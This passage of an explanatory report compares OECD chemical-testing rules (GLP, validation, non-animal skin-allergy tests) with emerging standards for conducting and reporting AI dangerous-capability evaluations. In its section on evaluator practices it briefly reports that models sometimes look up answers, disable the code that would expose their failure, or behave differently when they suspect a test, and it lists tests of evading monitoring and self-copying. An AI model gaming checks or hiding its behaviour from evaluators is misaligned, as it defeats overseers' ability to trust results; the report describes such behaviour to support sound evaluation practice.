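Relevance is harder to establish than reproducibility. A test might give the same answer in ten laboratories and still fail to predict harm in people. Developers therefore compare its results with existing knowledge of the reference chemicals, which often comes from animal tests with their own errors. According to the criteria, laboratories should ideally collect validation data under GLP, so the conduct rules can also help establish whether a test method is sound.

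The brochure puts the cost of refining and validating a method at several hundred thousand euros. Developers ideally complete this work before the OECD project begins, so the money has to come from elsewhere. In 2023, the coordinators called for urgent national and regional funding, especially for methods developed by a single laboratory.

Guidance Document 34 has lasted more than 20 years. The OECD says the document's principles were written for biological tests but may apply to others. *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34* (Kovatch, 2024) reports that the coordinators have agreed to revise it. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026), a session description for a toxicology congress, says the revision will include clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation and more practical advice on training other laboratories. Like the GLP Principles,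 the document covers many kinds of test, which may help explain why it has needed revision less often than the test guidelines.

### Skin allergy without animals

Tests for skin sensitisation, in which a chemical makes a person allergic to it, show how far methods can change while the conduct rules stay the same. The first guidelines, in 1981, included a test in which laboratories exposed guinea pigs to a chemical, waited, exposed them again and looked for a skin reaction. In 2002, the OECD added the local lymph node assay, a mouse test that ends before the allergic reaction itself. Laboratories apply the chemical to the ears of mice and measure how fast cells multiply in nearby lymph nodes.

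Biologists had meanwhile worked out the main steps that lead to the allergy, and laboratories developed a test that needs no live animals for each of the first three steps.

| Step | Example of a test | Positive result | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical binds to skin proteins | Direct peptide reactivity assay | The chemical uses up more than 6.38% of two protein fragments, on average | 442C (2015) |
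| Skin cells respond | KeratinoSens | A marker gene becomes at least 1.5 times as active | 442D (2015) |
| Immune cells become active | h-CLAT | One of two surface proteins reaches a set level: 150% of the control for CD86 or 200% for CD54 | 442E (2016) |
| Immune cells multiply | Local lymph node assay in mice | Cell growth is at least three times that in the control | 429 (2002) |

None of the first three tests is reliable enough to replace the mouse test by itself, so for several years companies combined them and argued the case for each chemical. Two regulators could reach different conclusions from the same results.

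Test Guideline 497, adopted in June 2021, replaced this argument with fixed rules for combining the tests. The OECD calls such a combination a defined approach, and this was the first to become a guideline. Its simplest version uses the majority result of three tests. Suppose a chemical uses up 30% of the protein fragments, raises the marker gene's activity by a factor of only 1.2, and brings CD86 to 210% of the control. The first and third tests are positive, so the chemical counts as a sensitiser. If the first two tests agree, the laboratory does not need the third. If a result falls too close to a threshold, the outcome may be inconclusive.

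A vote can be more accurate than any of its parts. If each test were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right with probability:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

In practice, the tests' errors are not fully independent. For example, some chemicals cause allergies only after enzymes in the skin have changed them, and more than one of the tests may miss these chemicals.

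The evaluation behind the guideline compared the vote with results from mice and from older patch tests on human volunteers. It also compared the mouse test with the human data. The approximate figures were:

| Comparison | Sensitisers correctly identified | Non-sensitisers correctly identified | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-out-of-three vote against mouse data | 82% | 85% | 84% |
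| Two-out-of-three vote against human data | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| Mouse test against human data | 94% | 22% | 58% |

On these figures, the vote predicted human results better than the mouse test it was meant to replace. The mouse test rarely missed a sensitiser but raised many false alarms. The human data included only about ten non-sensitisers, so a single chemical could shift the percentages in the third column by around ten points. The evidence that the vote can match the mouse test is stronger than the evidence for how much better it is.

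The vote does not estimate how potent a sensitiser is. Other versions of Guideline 497 sort chemicals into potency categories, using the strength of the laboratory results together with a computer prediction. In 2025, the OECD added a statistical model that estimates a dose from which regulators can begin a risk calculation, and in 2026 it added a regression model for the same purpose.

The 2025 revision also led to a dispute about three more computer models. Coordinators found errors in the documents describing them, questioned their performance and worried about commercial secrets. An extra meeting did not resolve the dispute, so the models stayed out of the revision. Ineris reported that the coordinators had approved only the statistical model and some new thresholds. Slankster-Schmierer (2025) writes in *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates* that the published guideline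 also allows alternative laboratory tests.

### Performance standards for similar methods

Several companies may sell tests that work the same way, such as different brands of laboratory-grown human skin. Fully validating every brand would be wasteful, and a guideline that named only one would give its maker a monopoly. The OECD therefore publishes performance standards, which let a similar method, often called a "me-too" method, qualify with less work.

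The standards are based on a method that has already been validated. They list the essential features that a similar method must share, the reference chemicals it must test, and the accuracy and reproducibility it must reach. The skin irritation standards use 20 reference chemicals, half of them irritants. A new skin model must correctly identify at least 80% of the irritants (eight of ten) and 70% of the other chemicals (seven of ten), and get at least 75% right overall.

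A model can do well on such a short list by luck. One that identifies only 65% of irritants in general would still have about a 26% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Requiring the same essential features reduces this risk, because the developer starts from a design that already works.

The targets also depend on the quality of the older data. In the traditional eye irritation test on rabbits, results for moderate irritants vary widely. A 2024 correction to one eye guideline cites this variation to justify accepting methods that correctly identify only 50% of these irritants. A good method might fail a higher target because it didn't reproduce the rabbits' inconsistent results.

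Commercial products used in the tests can also be discontinued. EpiSkin was one of two skin models on which the OECD had based its performance standards for skin corrosion and irritation. Its manufacturer stopped selling it at the end of 2024, and the OECD removed it from both guidelines the following June. Companies can still use their existing EpiSkin results without repeating the tests with another brand.

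A product needed for a test can be hard to obtain even while it exists. In 2025, Norway reported difficulty obtaining the cells for a test of immune damage. The coordinators approved the guideline on condition that the supplier offered fair terms and a Norwegian laboratory received the cells. Even an accurate method would be a poor basis for mutual acceptance if only some countries could use it.

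### Applying GLP to cells

GLP needed much less adjustment. The 1997 text defines a test system as any biological, chemical or physical system used in a study, which includes a dish of human cells as well as a rat. But some of the rules cover the arrival, health and separation of animals, and laboratories needed advice on how to apply them to cell cultures.

In 2004, the OECD's working group on GLP published Advisory Document 14, which explains how to apply the GLP principles to tests on cultured cells. A laboratory can record where its cells came from and how many times it has regrown them, much as it would record the source and age of an animal. It can check cultures for contamination instead of examining animals for disease. The requirements for a Study Director, a study plan and an archive stay the same.

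The working group has handled other changes in laboratories the same way, issuing advisory documents on computerised systems in 2016 and data integrity in 2021. These documents explain the Principles without amending them, but inspectors use them, so a laboratory today has to meet expectations that are not in the 1997 text.

In 2018, the OECD published broader guidance on good practice for in vitro methods (tests on cells or tissues outside a living body). It refers laboratories to Advisory Document 14 for GLP and also helps scientists develop methods that are ready for validation. The OECD issued a second edition in December 2025. Its additions include checks on human serum, such as whether donors consented to its commercial use and whether a laboratory can trace it.

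This guidance belongs partly to each side of the division. It covers how laboratories handle cells and keep records, yet the Test Guidelines coordinators approve its revisions. The quality of a cell culture can determine whether a cell test works at all, so the people who write methods have good reason to care about laboratory practice.

Blinding raises a similar difficulty. In discussions about a reproductive toxicity study, testing laboratories and ECHA noted that staff who know which samples came from treated animals may measure them differently. The problem could arise in many kinds of test, but the GLP Principles have no rule on blinding. In 2025, the coordinators agreed to add a "blinding yes/no" entry to the health guidelines they were correcting. The entry requires laboratories to report whether they used blinding, but does not require them to use it. Adding the entry to these guidelines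 was probably easier than reopening the Principles, but it left out the guidelines that were not being corrected.

### The 2025 and 2026 updates

The OECD announced 56 updates in June 2025, according to Slankster-Schmierer, who works for ICAPO. Some tightened existing methods. For example, a revised test on an aquatic plant now requires laboratories to measure the chemical's concentration, which the old version only recommended. ECHA's dispute over dimethyl glutarate had shown why such measurements matter.

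Other updates dealt with how to interpret results. Laboratories often compare a new result with the range seen in their past control groups. A laboratory that runs its tests badly will have an unusually wide range, which can make a real effect look normal. The OECD revised two guidelines on genetic mutations to make laboratories consider the quality of those past data. The coordinators did not assume that the same wording would suit two related tests.

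A third change fixed a problem that an earlier update had caused. In 2022, the OECD introduced new rules for interpreting a test of hormone production in cells. Researchers working on an improved version of the test later found that the rules changed the results for some of the chemicals that laboratories use to prove their competence. The 2025 revision made the expected results consistent with the rules again. Frequent revision lets the OECD correct its methods, but each revision can also introduce errors.

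*OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the OECD published new cell-based guidelines on genetic damage, a hormone receptor and liver enzymes. The OECD also added two methods to the guideline on skin cell responses, including one that avoids serum from unborn calves. *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a new guideline for measuring how much dust powders release. A copyright question about European standards it partly reproduced had kept that guideline out of the 2025 meeting. Another new guideline covers a ten-day feeding test on bumblebees, so the OECD is still adding animal tests as it moves away from laboratory mammals.

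### Regulators and animal tests

A non-animal guideline gives companies a recognised alternative, but whether they must use it depends on the law. In 2013, the European Union banned the sale of cosmetics newly tested on animals. In 2016, it changed REACH so that companies must first consider non-animal tests for skin sensitisation. Governments did not agree how to combine the results of these tests until they adopted Guideline 497 five years later.

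The EU has more recently updated its law to match the OECD's 2024 methods. CIRS Group's *EU Revises Testing Methods for Chemical Substances under REACH* lists updated cell-based tests for skin allergy and non-animal approaches to eye damage among the changes of December 2025. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission published a plan to phase out animal testing in chemical safety assessments. The plan contains 22 actions, according to *Chemicals* (2026), a bulletin from the testing company Eurofins. In the United States, the FDA announced in April 2025 that it would reduce animal testing for antibody drugs and some other medicines.

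Skin and eye damage were relatively easy to start with because they involve accessible tissues and fairly short chains of events. The OECD says non-animal methods can now assess these hazards for most chemicals on the market. Harm that develops over months or depends on several organs is much harder to reproduce in a dish. In 2025, the OECD revised seven guidelines for tests on rodents and fish so that laboratories can freeze tissue for later analysis of genes and other molecules. Such data might eventually help scientists replace these tests, but for now laboratories still have to use animals.

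## 2023 to 2026: rules for conducting and reporting AI evaluations

US regulators wrote conduct rules for chemical testing after they found that a laboratory's records could not support its reports. Early published guidance on AI evaluations focused mostly on reports. Many leading AI companies have committed to regular dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Some of these commitments date back to voluntary pledges made to the White House in 2023. Companies often publish the results with a new model, in a document called a model report or system card.

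An outsider reading a model report is in much the same position as FDA was when Syntex sent it the rat study of naproxen. The report gives results and conclusions, but the records behind them stay with the company. From 2025, researchers and governments drew up guidance on what these reports should contain, and then on how to run the evaluations.

### The STREAM checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting the results of fixed test suites. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six parts and covers only chemical and biological hazards, though the group thinks it would be fairly easy to extend to others.

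| Part | Examples of what a model report should give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The harm that the test relates to, the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers |
| Elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) | The exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques used |
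| Performance | Average or maximum scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Comparison | The scores of human experts, or a reason for leaving them out |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Much of this resembles the reporting list in Test Guideline 202. The separate GLP list includes the names of the people responsible and the place where the laboratory stores its records, but STREAM has no criterion for either.

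McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A developer could therefore satisfy all 28 criteria with a badly designed test or made-up scores. The group justifies the standard partly by citing corporate deception in other industries, including Volkswagen's manipulation of its diesel emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx. A reporting checklist might have helped with the concealed Vioxx data, but it would have done little about the manipulated emissions tests.

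Some details of a biological weapons evaluation are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give these to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that party in the model report. The STREAM statement only has to cover what the developer left out, whereas the quality assurance statement in a GLP study covers the whole report.

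### Three model reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two analysts scored the report independently and settled their differences with a third. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object.

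Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met in one or more of the reports, and eight of those were fully met in at least one. No single evaluation met nearly as many. The best-documented evaluation in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. None of the three reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or specific conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion.

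The omissions could change how a reader understood a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, so the new model seemed no more capable. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from several. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used but did not warn in its report that the easier format might have hidden an improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not departed from an agreed method.

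Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. Readers of the original chart would not have learned that the model was about as good as a specialist. The comparison with experts is imperfect because those in virology took a harder version of the test than the model did.

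All three analysts had helped write STREAM. The companies published their reports before the standard existed, so the low scores show how far practice was from the new checklist, not that the companies had broken a rule. The analysts chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Some other companies had published nothing about their flagship models, or too little to score.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, found similar gaps. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, covering AI tests in general. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule, the published record lacked at least one of the basic settings another evaluator would need to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the limit on answer length. When a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, the outside party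 filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developer none.

A company may have complete logs that it never published, so settings missing from a public database do not prove that the evaluator failed to record them. The survey does show that outsiders can rarely check a score by repeating the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

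### The EU Code of Practice

STREAM is a proposal by researchers, and developers can ignore it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it has more force because signing it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave the European Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

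Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluator meant to test and not a fault in the experiment, such as a broken scoring program. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the evaluation gets the same result.

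These are qualities of a good result, while the GLP Principles mostly cover what people must do and record. A developer can hardly demonstrate reproducibility without records of the model version and settings, so the Code's requirement creates a reason to keep them. But a laboratory could repeatedly reproduce a mistake, and a sound result could come from an evaluation whose logs were later deleted. The missing logs would violate GLP even if the result were correct, as with the flooded archive in the water flea example.

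### NIST's drafts

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on voluntary guidance. On 30 January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on test suites scored by software. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: setting objectives and choosing a test suite, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate models, whether they work for a developer, a customer or an independent evaluator.

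NIST acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". It asked readers which of the draft's practices were already established and which were still emerging, and accepted comments until 31 March. When the OECD adopted the GLP Principles in 1981, member countries had already applied them provisionally, so they had a better idea of what laboratories could manage. In July 2026, the International Network's guidance still referred readers to the initial draft.

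NIST is also working on a more general standard for testing AI, as part of its "zero drafts" project. Zero drafts are preliminary texts that NIST writes with public input and then proposes to private standards bodies. NIST published an outline of the testing standard in 2025 and asked for comments by 12 September. As of 30 July 2026, the project page still listed only an outline. The standard is meant to give organisations a general framework for testing and "will not focus on specific TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). It resembles the GLP Principles in this respect, but NIST also intends it to help organisations decide what to test and why.

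A companion zero draft on public documentation for models and datasets had reached a full text by July 2026. It contains some requirements, marked "shall", which NIST says apply only to those who choose to claim that a document or process conforms to the standard. The draft has no equivalent of the US penalties for a false claim of GLP compliance.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced on 7 August, is more flexible still. It sets out a four-stage method for each organisation to build an assessment around its own goals. Two companies could follow it correctly and produce assessments that nobody could compare. That may suit a hospital choosing software for its own wards, but it would not allow one regulator to rely on an evaluation done for another regulator.

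On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help a person gets from AI on a task, compared with existing tools such as an internet search.

The White House has finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported on 4 August that the government had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. Outsiders therefore could not compare the framework with GLP at that time.

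### The International Network's guidance

The most detailed of the documents on conduct comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They completed their first guidance on best practice in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul.

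The guidance is for independent evaluators who use existing test suites with automatic scoring. Like GLP, it does not cover how to build a test suite or interpret the results. It also excludes studies of human uplift, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The Network says many of the practices also apply to AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, but refers readers elsewhere for the additional problems that agents raise.

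Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments and finds a suitable set of 200 questions. Following the Network's guidance, the evaluator first states the purpose of the evaluation, defines the ability to be measured and explains why these questions measure it. The evaluator then sets the protocol, which covers the choice of questions, the wording of prompts, the model's settings and the scoring.

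The evaluator may then need to adjust the protocol, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The Network regards this as a legitimate part of elicitation but wants every change recorded, with its reason and its effect on the results. It also advises dividing the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator might explore the model's behaviour with four questions, use 147 to compare prompts and settings, and keep the last 49 for the reported score. Nobody should look at those 49 during the adjustments.

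The division has a cost. If the model answers 60% of questions correctly, the standard error of a score based on n questions is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

With 49 questions, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 points either way. With all 200 questions, the interval would be about 7 points either way.

But an evaluator who used all 200 questions for both purposes would bias the result. Suppose the evaluator tries ten equally good prompts, whose scores differ only by chance, and reports the highest score. If those differences are independent, the reported score will on average be about 1.54 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 3.5 points, the evaluator would on average report about 65% for a model whose true score is 60%. The Network calls failing to separate the questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes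 in elicitation. It presents the proportions as a rule of thumb, since a very large suite would not need to devote three-quarters of its questions to adjustments.

GLP addresses a similar temptation by requiring laboratories to keep abandoned tests on the master schedule, where an inspector can see them. The Network advises evaluators to label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and to record the settings they tried and discarded. These records would serve the same purpose if an outsider could see them.

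The evaluator should keep the full logs, including everything the model received and produced and any interaction with its surroundings. If a second AI model grades the answers, the evaluator should keep its logs too, and someone should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements. The evaluator should also record the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the evaluation code for each result.

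Several of these practices correspond closely to GLP. Checking an automatic grader against human graders is like calibrating an oxygen meter. Recording the provider is like recording the batch of a solvent, because two companies can offer the same model with materially different capabilities. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores to detect a badly configured copy, much as a laboratory checks that a bottle's contents match its label.

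Other precautions have no equivalent in a water flea test. Models sometimes find the answers online or disable the part of a program that would show their solution had failed. They may also behave differently if something in the prompt suggests that they are being tested. The Network therefore advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, and to use software to search the rest for cheating. If a model's output mentions being tested, the evaluator should report this with the score. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such a remark proves little.

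All of this is advice. The Network acknowledges that small evaluators may be unable to do everything and leaves open which items they should drop first. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one Network member, the French institute INESIA, suggests starting from the decision that the evaluation will inform and running light tests before expensive ones. This is a sensible way to save money, but an evaluator who can choose which records to keep is not yet working under conduct rules in the GLP sense, because a GLP laboratory must archive its records even when the study is small.

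### How far evaluators agree

Government institutes and the experts they consult have not settled some questions about reporting. In February 2026, AISI reported that participants in the Network's discussions had not agreed how flexible a report template for independent evaluators should be, because evaluations vary so much. They had also left open how much information to share. Canada's institute later argued, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, that evaluators should by default disclose as much as possible, except details that would help an attacker or let future models train on the questions.

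GLP avoids much of this conflict because government inspectors can examine the raw data in confidence. AI evaluation has had to depend more on published reports, so evaluators face a harder choice between withholding dangerous details and giving readers enough to check a claim.

A separate project, Evals-Consensus, has tried to establish what evaluators already agree on. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the others. The organisers registered their protocol in advance and invited people from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). David Manheim, introduced as the project's head of methodology in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, also worked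 on the survey of published results by Reuel and colleagues.

The project started with a systematic literature review, which Reuel and colleagues describe. The search found 748 candidate papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 52 proposed practices or reporting standards for AI evaluation. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from these 52 papers and sorted them by the stage of evaluation they applied to. The Delphi exercise could then help establish which recommendations had broad support.

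ALTER, an Israeli research organisation where Manheim works, reported in mid-2026 that the Delphi process was complete and that the team was writing up the results (ALTER, 2026). ALTER hopes the results will make both agreement and disagreement clearer to policymakers and standards bodies, but does not present them as a final answer on how to evaluate AI. It has also begun early-stage work on AI evaluation in a joint group of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

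Agreement among experts would not by itself show that a practice works. A panel might unanimously recommend three separate sets of questions, and the statistics above are a reason to accept that recommendation. For software that searches transcripts for cheating, someone would also have to measure how much cheating it misses.

### Seven GLP requirements and their AI counterparts

The table compares seven central requirements of the GLP Principles and their monitoring system with STREAM, the Network's guidance and recent proposals for outside evaluators. "Advised" means that these documents recommend the practice but do not require it.

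| GLP requirement | Nearest counterpart for AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A study plan that the Study Director signs before the study begins | The Network recommends preregistration, with approval of the experiments before work on the model starts | Advised, without a named signatory |
| One Study Director responsible for the whole study and its report | None in STREAM or the Network's guidance | Missing |
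| Quality assurance by staff who take no part in the study | Checks on graders, code and transcripts, but no rule on who should make them | Missing as a separate role |
| Prompt, traceable raw data | Full logs with the model version, provider, code version and settings | Close counterpart, but only advised |
| A record of amendments and deviations, with reasons | A record of each change to the protocol, its reason and its effect, and of faults found while debugging | Close counterpart, but only advised |
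| A secure archive, with a retention period set by the regulator | Advice to retain the logs, with no custodian or period | Advised in part |
| Inspection by a national monitoring authority | Independent evaluators working inside AI companies | Proposed, with private evaluators in place of a public authority |

The closest matches are for records that software can produce. A technician must record the number of immobile water fleas by hand, but an evaluation program can save every prompt and answer automatically, which is partly why the Network recommends two such programs, Inspect and Moonshot. Good raw data should therefore be cheaper to collect for an AI evaluation than for many animal studies. They may also be more important, because an outsider cannot always repeat the evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very detailed report may not allow replication if the developer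 used a private version of the model or the test.

The Network's form of preregistration is stricter than a GLP study plan in one respect, because evaluators should review and approve draft reports of the results, as well as the experiments, before they start setting up the model. This makes it harder to change the planned analysis once an unwelcome score appears. But a GLP plan and its amendments are signed and dated. If an evaluator's plan is unsigned, undated and kept private, an outsider cannot tell whether somebody changed it afterwards.

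The lack of a responsible person matters more than it may seem. McCaslin and colleagues describe evaluations that many internal teams and outside contractors carry out under intense time pressure. Long animal studies can also involve several teams, but the Study Director is responsible for the whole study. Without such a person, each team in an AI company could truthfully describe its own part while nobody took responsibility for the conclusion.

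Published reports cannot easily fill this gap. Reuel and colleagues designed their Evaluation Cards around information that evaluators are likely to publish. They left pre-run commitments, pilot tests, and mid-run corrections to other mechanisms, such as preregistration systems. These are among the things a GLP inspector would most want to see, because they show whether the evaluator followed the plan.

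GLP quality assurance staff are independent of the study but may work for the same company as the people they check, and even for the manufacturer of the chemical. Proposals for AI often focus instead on independence from the developer. Even a completely independent evaluator would benefit from an internal check, since it could accidentally use the wrong version of a model or overlook a fault in its own scoring program. Industrial Bio-Test was a separate company from Monsanto and Syntex, but it still produced unreliable studies.

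### Auditors inside AI companies

Several groups have proposed that private auditors examine AI companies, somewhat as government inspectors examine chemical laboratories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of the companies' safety and security practices. Its contributors include staff of AI evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and of the product-testing company UL Solutions. An audit of practices resembles the part of a GLP inspection that covers a laboratory's management, which can reveal weaknesses that no single test report would show.

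In September 2026, several AI company leaders called for outside organisations to place evaluators inside AI developers. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls on all frontier AI companies to accept such evaluators and let them examine models, training, deployment, safeguards and serious incidents.

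Under the letter's conditions, evaluators would keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies could not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Each company should also work with more than one evaluation organisation and allow them to publish their disagreements. The financial conditions resemble those the OECD sets for GLP inspectors.

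Access alone would not guarantee a useful audit, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An audit's usefulness also depends on what evaluators may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares short summaries with detailed public reports. Summaries are quicker to prepare and less likely to expose a security weakness, but outsiders cannot use them to judge the evidence. Detailed reports give readers more to check.

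The paper recommends reporting in detail at least every quarter and giving the developer no power to block adverse findings. An exit clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let a company stop publication when the findings were bad. The developer could publish a response naming the person responsible for each change it accepts. That would assign responsibility for correcting a fault, but still not for the original evaluation.

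The AI Evaluator Forum has a longer set of independence rules, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers them full of loopholes, arguing that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives the invented example of an evaluator who has left an AI company, takes money from a relative's charity, and receives a generous job offer from the same company during the evaluation.

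Tighter rules could deal with the job offer. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator who depends on a company for access may fear not being invited back after a critical report. This objection is harder to answer, because neither independent funding nor full editorial control would remove that pressure. GLP laboratories face a related conflict, since the sponsor pays for the study and can take its business elsewhere, but the monitoring authority that inspects them does not need the sponsor's goodwill to return.

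Inspectors also need legal powers. In the 1970s, FDA could not make Industrial Bio-Test supply a complete list of its studies. Embedded evaluators who rely on a voluntary agreement could face the same problem if a company declined to show them a failed run, and no regulator could then reject the result.

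## 2023 to 2026: who writes and validates the tests for AI hazards

The guidance from NIST and the International Network is for evaluators who already have a test suite and want to run it properly. Someone has to write the suite first, and someone should check that a high score means what people take it to mean. For chemicals, the OECD's experts and national coordinators oversee both jobs before a method becomes a Test Guideline. Many AI test suites exist, but governments have no common procedure for adopting one.

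An AI counterpart to Test Guideline 202 would cover a single endpoint, such as a model's ability to work out why a virology experiment failed. It would set the number and format of the questions, how answers are graded, which tools the model can use, and the minimum effort for elicitation. It would also need validity criteria, which might require an evaluator to show that nearly all the tasks worked and that a familiar older model scored within an expected range, much as laboratories check that their water fleas respond as expected to potassium dichromate.

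### The authors of current tests

AI companies, government institutes, non-profit evaluators and universities all write tests for AI hazards. The table lists some well-known examples.

| Hazard | Test | Author | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio and partners | Troubleshoot virology experiments |
| Biology | LAB-Bench | FutureHouse, a research non-profit | Answer questions on laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and cloning |
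| Cyber | Cybench | Researchers at Stanford University | Solve problems from hacking competitions |
| Cyber | Intercode | Researchers at Princeton University | Solve mostly easier hacking problems |
| Autonomy | Time-horizon tasks | METR | Complete technical tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to hours |
| Autonomy | RepliBench | The UK's AI Security Institute | Perform steps that a model would need to copy itself to other computers |
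| Deception | Stealth and situational awareness tests | Google DeepMind | Evade monitoring and reason about its own situation |

These organisations choose what to measure as well as how to measure it, two decisions that chemical regulation keeps apart.

Developers use some of the same test suites, but often in different versions. In 2025, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, as short-answer questions, while Anthropic kept the multiple-choice format. A model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 55% in Anthropic's format and 40% in OpenAI's. OpenAI also used an easier version of SecureBio's virology test than the one SecureBio later recommended.

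A model can get different scores even on identical questions. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* gives the example of a model with several reasoning-effort settings. Running it on "high" instead of "max" may change the score, and evaluators do not always report which setting they used.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The nearest thing in AI to the ring trials for chemical methods is a series of joint exercises by members of the International Network, which began in November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and it examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

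The third and largest exercise dealt with AI agents. Institutes from eight countries and the European Commission took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not list the United States, also a member of the Network, among the participants. One strand covered cyber attacks, and another covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The main purpose was to study the methods, not to rank the models.

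In the cyber strand, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two openly available models, which they call Model E and Model F, on Cybench and Intercode. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the institutes agreed on baseline settings that gave the agent ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time.

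Changing the prompt noticeably affected success rates. Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks with the baseline prompt and 62.0% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Model F's success rate fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with a prompt that included a worked example. The token limit mattered less. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warns that this may not hold for more capable models, which might make better use of the extra tokens.

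Repeated attempts often gave different results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. The scoring rule therefore matters a great deal. If a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, its average score on that task is 20%, but the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, while a company that wants a reliable assistant would care more about the average. A guideline would have to specify which figure to report, just as Test Guideline 202 specifies the EC50.

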